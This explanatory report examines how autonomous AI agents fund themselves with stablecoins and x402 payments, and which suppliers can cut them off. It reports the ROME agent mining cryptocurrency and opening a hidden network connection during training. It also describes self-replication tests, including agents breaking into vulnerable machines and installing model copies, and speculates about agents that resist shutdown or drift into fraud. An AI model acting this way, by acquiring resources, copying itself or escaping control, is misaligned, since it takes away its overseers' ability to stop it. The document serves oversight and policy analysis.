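# Cutting off compute to autonomous AI agents that pay with cryptocurrency

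## How an agent turns cryptocurrency into a running program

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools, keep files and act over hours or weeks. Most agents run on the account of a person or company, who pays for the server and the model and can stop the agent by closing the program or cancelling its access. A self-funding agent pays those bills with money it controls. The money is usually cryptocurrency, because a program can hold a crypto wallet without the legal identity it would need to open a bank account.

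Such an agent may do harm, or may keep running after the person who started it has lost interest. Stopping it then depends largely on its suppliers. It needs compute, the rented processing it runs on, and a way to move its money. A company that provides either one is a chokepoint, meaning that it can refuse, suspend or freeze the agent.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the agent's finances as an inequality. The agent supports itself if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], covers what it costs to run over the same period:

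E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

C_inf is the cost of inference, or running a trained model to get an answer. C_tool covers outside tools and data, C_cloud covers the server and storage, C_tx covers cryptocurrency transfer fees, and C_retry covers failed attempts. An agent that earns less than the total of these costs can still run for a while on money somebody sent it.

### Wallets, coins and exchanges

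A cryptocurrency wallet contains a cryptographic key that signs for an address. The coins are entries in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and each entry belongs to an address. Whoever has the key for that address can spend the money. A key is short enough to fit in a text file, so software can use one as readily as a person can. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain protocol. This is true of the keys, but some of the tokens they control can be disabled.

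Only the holder of a self-custodial wallet has its key, whereas a company keeps the key to a custodial wallet and signs transactions when the customer asks, so it can also refuse to sign. Wallet software may also impose limits. Circle's *Meet Steve* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight agents bet on World Cup matches from their own wallets, and none could raise its own spending cap. Circle also states there that it does not verify, screen or monitor the agents that use its wallet tools.

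Bitcoin and ether are the native coins of their own blockchains. No company issues them, and their prices move with the market. A stablecoin is a token designed to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The largest are USDT, issued by the company Tether, and USDC, issued by the company Circle. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, put the supply of all stablecoins at $307.7 billion in August 2026, including $183.2 billion of USDT.

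*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents pay overwhelmingly in stablecoins because these give them a predictable unit of account. Servers and model access are priced in dollars, so if bitcoin fell, an agent with its savings in bitcoin could have enough for only three weeks of server rent instead of a month. The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle can freeze an address, which stops it from moving their token, and both do so in response to sanctions requests.

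An exchange is a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges are usually where customers' identities are checked, a process called KYC ("know your customer"). In the United States, this follows from 2013 guidance by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, which classes businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation has therefore applied mainly where money moves between banks and blockchains. If an agent's owner buys USDC at an exchange and sends it to the agent, the owner is an identified customer of the exchange. But if other wallets pay the agent directly and its suppliers accept stablecoin, the agent itself may never deal with an exchange.

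### The x402 exchange

According to Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, buying an online service normally requires an account, a payment method and an API key. The key is a secret string that the customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Someone has to set these up, and the payment method is typically a card. Cards are poorly suited to small purchases because the fees include a fixed charge. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the standard US online rate at Stripe, a payment processor, as 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fee on a one-cent request would be about thirty times the price.

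HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, has long included a status code for payments, 402 "Payment Required", but almost nobody used it. Allen and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier micropayments to people finding it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can make such decisions repeatedly without this problem.

x402 is a protocol that puts the old code to work. Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, started it and handed it to a new standards body that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July 2026 with 40 members, among them Circle, Stripe, Visa, Google and Amazon Web Services. Combining Coinbase's *How it works* with Cloudflare's *x402*, a purchase goes like this:

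1. The agent requests something from a seller's server, such as a data file or an answer from a model.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain network and the address to pay.
3. The agent's software writes out a payment, signs it with the wallet's key, and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that checks whether it is valid and matches the terms.
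5. The server does the work and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the stablecoin moves.
6. The server delivers the result with a confirmation of payment.

Each signed payment authorizes a single transfer of a specific amount, with no subscription or standing approval behind it (Fireblocks, *x402 concepts*). *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Base, the network that carries most x402 traffic. The example specifies the payer's address, the seller's address and an amount of 0.001 USDC, and it is valid for 106 seconds. It also includes a one-time number that stops anyone from submitting it twice. The agent does not need native coins for the network fee because the facilitator pays it.

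Wang and colleagues compare the check in step 4 and the settlement in step 5 to a credit card hold and the later charge. Unlike a card payment, the transfer has no bank guaranteeing it between the two steps, and there is no chargeback once it settles. A seller who later learns something bad about the customer can therefore refuse further business but cannot reverse the payment.

Even a tiny purchase involves several companies. These are the seller, the token's issuer (usually Circle, since USDC is the most common asset) and the facilitator, which verifies and settles the payment. The facilitator never holds the money, and Cloudflare describes it as optional because a seller can verify and settle payments without one. In practice, sellers rely on a few facilitators. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed x402 payments for 280 days up to June 2026 and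 found that a single facilitator carried 63.54% of those on Base. In another count, the largest facilitator on the Solana network had a 67.72% share. Wang and colleagues attribute 99% of x402 transactions to 15 facilitators. Network companies are getting involved too. The Defiant reported in July 2026 that Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services both let the websites they carry charge agents per request in USDC.

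None of these companies can tell from the blockchain who controls a payment or whether an agent made it. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, and traced 85% of them to wallets paying themselves or others in the same linked cluster. They could confirm only $187,861 in payments from outside such a cluster to services in the public x402 catalogue. Independent trade could be much larger, since many recipients have no public name, but the total number of settlements doesn't show how many self-funding agents exist.

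x402 also has at least one rival, as Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) noted. Cloudflare's own tools support a second standard, the Machine Payments Protocol, which follows the same sequence of request, terms and payment.

### From a balance to a running program

An agent that receives cryptocurrency such as USDC in its wallet can use it to rent servers. The agent must already be running to sign a transaction, so a person or another agent must have paid for its first server.

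x402station's *vpsagent.fly.dev*, a directory entry for one small vendor, advertises servers for terms of 30 or 365 days at prices from $9.99 to $359.99, with no account. The USDC payment settles only once the new machine is reachable over the internet. *AgentMetal* describes a similar service that takes either USDC or a card. Pages like these establish that the offer exists. They are no evidence of how many agents take it up, or of how the vendors respond to complaints.

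Paying in cryptocurrency is not always anonymous. Cloudflare accepts USDC as well as cards at checkout (*Stablecoin payments*), but the customer has a Cloudflare account and connects the wallet on a Stripe-hosted page. Cloudflare says the payment fails if screening before the transaction flags the wallet.

The agent now has a machine and needs a model. Venice, a company that sells inference, accepts a wallet's signature in place of an API key and charges each request to a prepaid USDC balance. According to Venice's guide *Giving an Agent a Wallet and a Budget* (Aquino, 2026), the smallest top-up is $5, and the server refuses requests with code 402 once the balance falls below ten cents. Venice keeps the balance in its own ledger, so freezing the wallet's address doesn't affect money the agent has already paid in, though Venice can still refuse to serve the agent.

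Aquino calculates that a short question to a small model costs about seven millionths of a dollar, so $5 buys about three quarters of a million questions. An agent's requests cost far more because its software sends long instructions and a record of earlier steps with each one. Qu and colleagues cite about a dollar an hour as a very low operating cost for one system. At that rate, an agent that started with $100 and spent $10 on a month's server rental would use up the other $90 in under four days. Unless it earned more money in that time, the program would stay on the server until the rental ended but be unable to pay for model calls.

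An agent can also lose a way to buy compute when its seller's own supplier ends a service. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, among the services that take cryptocurrency. OpenRouter's *Crypto API* now reports that software can no longer buy credit directly, because Coinbase retired the service that made this possible. Customers can still pay through Coinbase, but on a web page. The change closed a fully automatic payment route, although nobody aimed it at agents.

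### Two kinds of agent

Which of these companies matters most depends on where the model runs.

An agent that buys inference keeps the program that runs its loop, its instructions, its notes and its keys on its server. These are mostly small text files, so a cheap machine is enough, and the agent can move to another host by copying them. The model runs on the provider's hardware, and the agent sends a request to the provider's systems for every step it takes. If the provider refuses to serve the agent and no other provider will sell to it, the agent stops at its next step, even if it has plenty of money and rents many servers.

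An agent that runs its own model has no such dependence. It uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, and the developer cannot recall copies already on other people's disks. But the agent needs more powerful hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes, and one with 400 billion takes up about 800 and needs several data-centre chips working together. Vendors sell the use of such chips over x402. Implexa's *x402 compute*, for example, lists plans with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run these models, alongside ordinary servers. Still, this agent pays more per hour of rental and has much more to copy when it moves. Its host supplies both the machine and, in effect, the inference.

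Both kinds have a host and a wallet. Qu and colleagues identify the host as the choke point for any agent that exists in only one place, since shutting down that machine disables the agent regardless of its balance.

### The chokepoints

The operators need different information before they can act. A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address without knowing where the agent runs, and a host that knows which server the agent uses can shut it down without knowing the agent's wallet. A seller that takes x402 payments can match the payer's address to what it delivered, because the signed payment contains that address.

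| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What they can do | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or rented chips | The hosting company | Refuse the rental, suspend the machine, decline to renew | Which server or customer account is the agent's |
| Inference (only for an agent that buys it) | The model provider | Cancel the API key, refuse a wallet, block a prepaid balance | The API key, account or wallet address behind the requests |
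| Stablecoin | The issuer, such as Circle or Tether | Freeze an address so that it cannot move the token | The wallet address |
| Exchange | The exchange company | Refuse a customer, hold funds, decline to convert them | The customer's account, or the address that sends or receives the money |
| Custodial wallet | The wallet company | Decline to sign, lower spending limits, close the account | The account that the agent uses |
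| Checkout payment | The payment processor, such as Stripe or Coinbase | Reject a wallet, or withdraw the service from a seller | The paying address, or the seller's account |
| x402 settlement (where the seller uses a facilitator) | The facilitator | Decline to verify or submit a payment | The address of the payer or the seller |

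## What agents have done so far to fund and copy themselves

Some agents have held large sums of money, and a few have used it to pay for their own servers. In the best-documented cases, people still supplied the money or rescued the system when it failed, and often one company ran everything the agent needed. Copying is further along than self-funding, at least in laboratories. Palisade Research, a security research group, reported in May 2026 that a leading model broke into deliberately weak machines and started a working copy of an open-weight model on them in 81% of attempts.

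### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by what they still need from people. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and work for long stretches, but a sponsor still pays for it and can stop it at any time. An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own money, buys its own services and meets the break-even condition, though it still runs on a single host.

At Level 3, the agent can also copy itself by renting more machines and transferring its keys, instructions and memory to them. The copies run without human help, so losing one machine no longer ends the agent. At Level 4, it can also rewrite its own code and strategy, test the changes and undo the ones that fail. It could then adapt when a platform bans it or it loses a source of income. Qu and colleagues say that no agent has fully reached Level 4, but they consider it a near-term possibility.

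Level 2 is harder to reach than it may look, because an agent that lives on a donation does not qualify.

At Level 3, how copies share money affects how easily someone can stop them. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue, all copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, or each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The shared wallet is the easiest to attack, because the developer can empty it and an issuer could cut off every copy at once by freezing its address.

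### What a day of running costs

Suppose an agent runs around the clock on MiniMax M2.5, a low-priced model, at the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite. It rents the cheapest server that x402station lists, makes a thousand paid data requests, and has to repeat a tenth of its model calls. The number of requests and the share of repeats are guesses.

| Cost | Basis | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 24 hours at $1 | $24.00 |
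| Tools and data | 1,000 requests at $0.001 | $1.00 |
| Server | $9.99 for 30 days | $0.33 |
| Transaction fees | The x402 facilitator pays them | $0.00 |
| Retries | One tenth of inference | $2.40 |
| Total | | $27.73 |

The agent therefore needs to earn about $832 every 30 days. Inference, including the repeated calls, makes up 95% of its expenses and the server about 1%. If a host closes the server, the agent loses at most $9.99 in rent, roughly what it spends on inference in ten hours, plus any work it had not saved elsewhere.

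The price of the model matters far more. With a model ten times as expensive, the daily bill rises to $265.33. Qu and colleagues warn that agent software such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, can be very costly to run. But an agent that ran only two hours a day and bought less data would need only about $2.60 a day.

Incomes of this size are plausible. Qu and colleagues cite a developer, Benavides, who reported on LinkedIn that an agent had written and published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is $28.57 a day, or 84 cents more than the total in the table. At that margin the agent would need about eight months to save for a second server and one week of operation on it, so an agent can reach Level 2 and still be far from Level 3. Benavides reported only one week of income, which came through a platform that could have stopped paying.

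The break-even formula leaves out losses from mistakes and theft, which can be much larger than the running costs. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send about $100,000 in ether, and neither agent could reverse its payment.

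### Agents that hold money

Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software for building an agent that pays its own bills. When first started, it creates an Ethereum wallet, signs with that wallet to get an API key, and begins following an opening instruction that its creator wrote. It pays for Linux servers, model calls and domain names in stablecoin. It switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton can copy itself by renting another machine, funding a new wallet and writing the copy's opening instruction. It can also edit its own code, except for protected rules that instruct the model to accept shutdown rather than harm anyone.

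Judged by its features alone, this reaches Level 4. But the servers and models both come from Conway Cloud, a service that Conway Research runs. The project's creator, who goes by Sigil, wrote of buying more physical servers to make room for automatons. Conway could stop an automaton and all its copies by closing their accounts, whereas Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that no single actor can easily shut down. Conway in turn depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

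That dependence could change, since the code is public and a programmer could adapt it to buy from other vendors. In the current design, a person writes the first instruction and can add money with a built-in command. Conway Research gives no figures for what any automaton has earned, so the project shows that somebody has built the software and a supplier for it, but not that any automaton has covered its costs.

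Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallet software, has reported that an OpenClaw agent funded a second agent with bitcoin. This is a step towards Level 3, though Alby has an interest in agents using bitcoin. If the first agent's bitcoin came from its owner, the owner paid for both agents. Using bitcoin also makes it harder to intervene, because nobody can freeze it the way an issuer can freeze a stablecoin.

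Agents in the Spore.fun experiment paid for servers with money they had raised. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched the experiment in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the agents on the social network X and on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the developers. Each agent issued a memecoin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate, promoted it on X, and paid Phala for computing from its treasury. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with its own wallet and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent whose token did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, was programmed to shut itself down.

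The original agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. By the time Hu and Rong wrote, all thirteen descendants had stopped and only the original was still running. It had $114,072 in its wallet on May 18, 2025. If that balance kept its value, it would last more than eleven years at the $27.73 a day shown in the table.

The software launched the tokens and the child agents automatically, and the model wrote the posts. The original agent posted 17,214 times between January and April 2025. The money came from traders betting that the tokens would rise in price. This was closer to raising funds from investors than to earning a wage, and it depended on a speculative boom that the agents did not control.

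People also did much to keep the agents going. Automated traders bought up the children's tokens at launch, which drove out other buyers, and the developers twice changed the launch procedure in response. Hu and Rong regard these repairs as crucial to the survival of later generations. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. One agent, Adam, posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the post to the conversations stored in Adam's memory, not to any intent. Tong set out the resulting rules in a memo.

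Phala states that its own servers host the agents. These servers use trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that hide a program and its keys from the machine's owner. The owner can still turn the machine off, and the Spore.fun developers had a kill switch for any agent. X also had power over the agents, because it requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its developer interface and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent that earns its income by promoting a token loses that income if it loses its account, even if its servers and wallets are untouched.

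Truth Terminal raised money in a similar way. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, created it as performance art that posted on X. Hu and Rong credit the agent with getting $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen and then issuing a memecoin, GOAT, whose total market value peaked at $1 billion. Marino and Juels write instead that somebody gave the agent a wallet with GOAT already in it, and that its promotion of the token raised the value to over $1 million. The accounts differ on who created the token but agree that the agent's publicity drove up the price. Truth Terminal is good evidence that an agent can attract money, but because neither account describes it paying for its own server or model, it is much weaker evidence that an agent can run without its creator.

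Most agents of this kind have a single source of income, usually a memecoin. Qu and colleagues consider them fragile because one change in a platform's policy could end that income.

### Mining during training

People built all of these agents to hold money. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent model called ROME that began mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to, while a team was training it on Alibaba's cloud. Mining means doing computations for a blockchain in return for new coins, and the graphics chips that train AI models can do it.

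Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's activity. The traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that led to it.

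The agent diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The tasks neither asked for nor required either action. The team reports the connection and the mining as separate findings and does not say that one was a means to the other, although Marino and Juels summarize the episode as an agent opening hidden network connections in order to mine.

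The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful outcomes. The logs are strong evidence that the agent took the actions but weaker evidence of why, and this is one team's account of its own system. The agent was not funding itself, since it used chips that the team had already provided and bought nothing with the proceeds. The episode does suggest that an agent can start to acquire money without anyone having designed it to. The host's ordinary security monitoring caught the agent, but conditions were favourable because the team owned the agent, could read its logs and had no reason to protect it.

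### Tests of copying

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks self-copying into parts and tests each one. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, copying onto new machines, and staying there for a long time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested, scoring above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 families.

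These percentages overstate how reliably the models succeed, because a model passes if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts has about a 52% chance of passing. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves at that point. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

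AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, follows 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Real-world success is probably rarer partly because an agent must complete every stage to copy itself. With four stages and a 60% chance of success at each, an agent that had one try per stage would complete all four 13% of the time, though a real agent could often try again.

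In May 2026, Palisade Research tested agents that break into a machine instead of renting one. Each agent had to get in, install a copy of a model along with the agent's software and instructions, and leave the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 6% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they installed Qwen's parameters because they had no access to their own. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate a year earlier was 6%.

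The target machines were deliberately vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out, so the rates would be lower against well-maintained systems. The experts Live Science interviewed worried less about an AI acting on its own than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. Relying on RepliBench, Allen and colleagues still describe copying onto outside infrastructure as out of reach in the August 2026 version of their survey, although Palisade's agents had by then done it on a test network.

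An agent that runs an open-weight model on stolen machines also avoids paying for servers and inference, which together make up nearly the whole bill in the table above. No vendor can cut it off by refusing its money or canceling an API key. Someone can still shut down the machine, but only after its owner notices the intruder. An agent that depends on a closed model gains less, because its copies still have to buy inference unless they switch to an open-weight model such as Qwen, and then they no longer run the same model as the original.

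These tests measure separate abilities under laboratory conditions, and none covers the whole cycle of earning money, renting a machine, moving to it and earning enough there to continue. The agents with wallets have mostly had people do part of the work.

### Unstoppable agents and whether they can earn a living

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, which may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. They say one might arise if someone deploys, perhaps maliciously, an agent meant to keep running, or if an agent built to provide some ordinary service escapes its restricted environment and copies itself. Being unstoppable is a stricter standard than Level 4, since several companies acting together might still stop an agent that no single company could, and no agent described above meets either standard.

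Their worry applies even to agents with harmless purposes. Money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them whatever its developer told it to do. The mining during ROME's training fits this idea, but a single case with an unclear cause cannot confirm it.

Marino and Juels argue that developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, meaning an ability that evaluators test for because it suggests a model could do great harm. Many evaluators already test whether models can acquire resources. Marino and Juels see little difference between acquiring resources in general and acquiring cryptocurrency, because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, including compute. A model needs resources to copy itself, so some replication tests check whether it can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

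A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet in moments for free, but it can't buy anything until the wallet holds money. Access to a wallet becomes dangerous when the agent also has a way to fund it. Qu and colleagues take seriously the objection that agents rarely earn enough to support themselves. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects on which the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard.

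That score is from October 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Allen and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, it would have roughly quadrupled by December 2026. An agent can also break even with a low success rate. At 2.5%, it needs an average of 40 attempts for each job it completes, so if an attempt costs $1, it breaks even on jobs that pay $40. It would be harder to find clients who keep hiring an agent that fails 39 times out of 40.

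There is less evidence of actual income. Ling and colleagues could confirm $187,861 in independent x402 purchases, or $671 a day. If all of that went to self-funding agents, it would keep about 24 of them running at the cost in the table. The total could be higher, and agents may also earn money through other channels, but this figure doesn't support the idea that large numbers of agents were already covering their costs through x402 sales. Qu and colleagues add that benchmarks seldom measure revenue and running costs together, which leaves even a capable agent's profits uncertain.

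They reply that an agent doesn't need to be good at most jobs. It can survive on one narrow kind of work, or work only when it's profitable, and falling model prices lower the income it needs. It can also live on money it didn't earn by working, as the original Spore.fun agent did. Qu and colleagues warn that crime may pay better than honest work, and an agent adjusting its methods to raise revenue could drift towards fraud even if its developer didn't intend it.

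Running out of money might not shut an agent down permanently. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design work about agents that outlive their owners, describes a hypothetical agent on decentralized infrastructure that freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes when anybody adds money, even decades later. An agent on an ordinary rented server could do this only if a copy of its files survived elsewhere, because the host may delete the disk once the rent stops.

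## Identity checks at cloud and hosting providers

Every agent that pays for its own computing has to rent a machine from someone. A host that checked its customers' identities could refuse the agent before it ran. An agent has no legal name, home or passport, so a thorough check would at least keep it from signing up by itself. But no US law in force requires hosting companies to check the identities of ordinary customers, and the one rule that would do so has been a proposal since January 2024. Newer rules and schemes mostly concern customers who rent hundreds or thousands of AI chips, and an agent that buys its inference doesn't need to rent any.

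### What a check consists of

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule, reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets out an identity check in detail. The rule would cover "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented machines on which customers can run whatever software they like. This includes shared virtual servers, whole machines and free trials. There is no minimum size, so the rule would apply to a $9.99 server as well as to a hall full of chips.

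Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the host would have to collect:

- a full legal name, or a business name and the jurisdiction of the business
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- an email address and a telephone number
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the times

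The host would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

An agent can supply an email address, a wallet address and an internet address without help, but it has no legal name or street address and can only borrow or invent them. Under the proposal's definitions, a customer is either a natural person or an organization such as a company or trust. An agent is neither, so the customer would have to be a person or organization behind it.

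The customer might be a company, so the host must also look for its beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. A person who set up a company to rent the agent's server, and who can still stop the agent, would probably count. If the agent had escaped everyone's control, the host would find no such person. The proposal leaves each host to write its own procedures for when to refuse the account in that case, what limited use to allow while it keeps checking, and when to close the account.

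After the account opens, customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and the host would periodically confirm that its information was still accurate. This matters because the person who passes the check may not be the one using the server. Someone can open an account honestly, start an agent on it and lose interest, leaving the agent unsupervised. The host can still contact that person, and investigators have a real name to follow up, but the check has not stopped the agent from using the server.

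When the customer is an agent, the wallet address may be the most useful item on the list. A host that found an abusive server could tell a stablecoin issuer which address the payment came from. An investigator who started from the address could ask hosts which server it was used to rent. The host would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

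Resellers make identity checks harder. They rent machines from a large provider and rent them out again in smaller pieces, so the provider may never learn who the final customer is. Under the proposal, US providers would have to ensure that each of their foreign resellers had its own written identification program. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failures would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

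### How hard the checks are to pass

The simple identity check in RepliBench was one of the tasks that models struggled with in early 2025. AISI's later figures pool several tasks, so they can't show whether this one got easier. Models have improved a great deal since, and it would be unwise to count on the check staying hard for them. But it is simpler than a good commercial check, which may compare a live face with a document or look the person up in an official register.

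RepliBench also measures only what a model can do alone. A person who wants an agent to keep running can pass the identity check for it, and better document checks won't catch that person because the documents are genuine.

Hosts today often ask for so little identifying information that there is nothing to fake. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's introduction to the proposed rule, summarizes 21 comments the department received on an earlier notice in 2021. Commenters reported that US providers did not collect a uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method. These comments describe industry practice and come from people with a stake in the outcome. They don't measure how often hosts that check identities catch false ones, which would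 be the most useful figure to have.

Banks have a longer history of customer checks than cloud providers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that US banks mostly failed to file the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, but also to more evasion by customers. Some split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

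The lesson about enforcement probably applies to hosts too, since they, like banks, lose money and customers when they check identities. The comparison is otherwise weaker, because a bank needs a licence that a regulator can take away, while almost anyone can start renting out servers.

### The rule that stayed a proposal

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write the rule on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. His order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for espionage or theft and moved to new ones before investigators arrived. It required the department to make US hosts verify the identity of their foreign customers, and allowed it to restrict accounts from particular foreign persons or countries. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added identity checks by foreign resellers and reports to the government when a foreigner rents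 computing to train a large AI model. The January 2024 proposal combined the requirements of both orders.

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note on chip exports by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the 2023 order as "now-repealed". The repeal removed the main legal basis for the reseller and training provisions, but the customer check rests on the 2021 order, which the repeal did not affect. The 2021 order also called for procedures to verify foreign sub-lessees, so it might support some checking of resellers' customers on its own. The department could still finalize the core of the rule, but it has not done so, and AGORA lists the document as proposed and not enacted.

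A finished rule would cover only some agents. Once a host had determined that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rule would require nothing more, so agents owned by Americans would face no further checks. The rule would not apply to hosts outside the United States unless they resold an American company's machines or ran their own in the United States. It would also exclude most sellers of inference, because their customers can't run software they choose themselves.

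The definition of an account requires a "formal business relationship" with a person in which the host records the details of transactions. A vendor that rents out a server for a month in return for one signed x402 payment might argue that it has no such relationship. The argument looks weak, since the vendor must keep track of which server the payment bought for 30 days, but the definition was not written with such sales in mind.

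### What the hosts object to

Cost came up most often in the comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized. Most commenters on current practice expected a burden, and many warned that compliance would be expensive. The worry is reasonable for cheap servers. If verifying one customer cost $2, a modest hypothetical figure, the check would use up a fifth of the first month's rent from a $9.99 server. Compliance costs can grow large, as they have in finance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

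In response, the department proposed letting each host fit its identity program to its size, products and risks. A host could also be exempted from the identity checks by showing that it ran a good program against abuse, which would look for warning signs and respond by, for example, closing accounts or accepting only trusted payment methods. A consortium would help smaller firms with tools and expertise. Some commenters thought the exemption defeated the purpose of the order. For agents, the exemption might work better than the identity checks, because a host that monitors its servers can catch an agent even when its owner's identity documents are in order.

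Some commenters thought the rule would be futile because serious criminals know how to avoid identity checks. This is a better reason to expect less of the rule than to have no rule at all. A false identity takes money and effort to obtain, and an agent that copies itself many times would need either many accounts or one account with suspiciously high activity.

Privacy and foreign trade are harder to settle. A host that keeps copies of its customers' identity documents is a target for thieves, and some customers, such as dissidents, have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. The proposal would limit who could see the records and suggests encrypting them. It also provides for non-documentary checks, which could help people without the usual documents, and asks hosts to plan redress for customers they cannot verify. But only foreign customers would have to go through the full check, and a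 host would have to question every customer to find out who is foreign. Commenters also warned that the threat of restrictions on particular countries would drive foreign customers to foreign hosts. An agent's owner could also switch to a foreign host, and moving an agent's few text files takes far less effort than moving a company's computer systems.

### Export controls on rented chips

The US government has since focused more on Chinese companies that rent the AI chips they are not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country even if exporting those chips to China was banned.

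The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had had a Senate version since December 2025. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief written after the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the policy institute IAPS was still urging the committee to amend the Senate version. That version covers only rented infrastructure, and IAPS wants it to include managed services for training and running models. The House version appears to cover online software too, which could include access to the models themselves.

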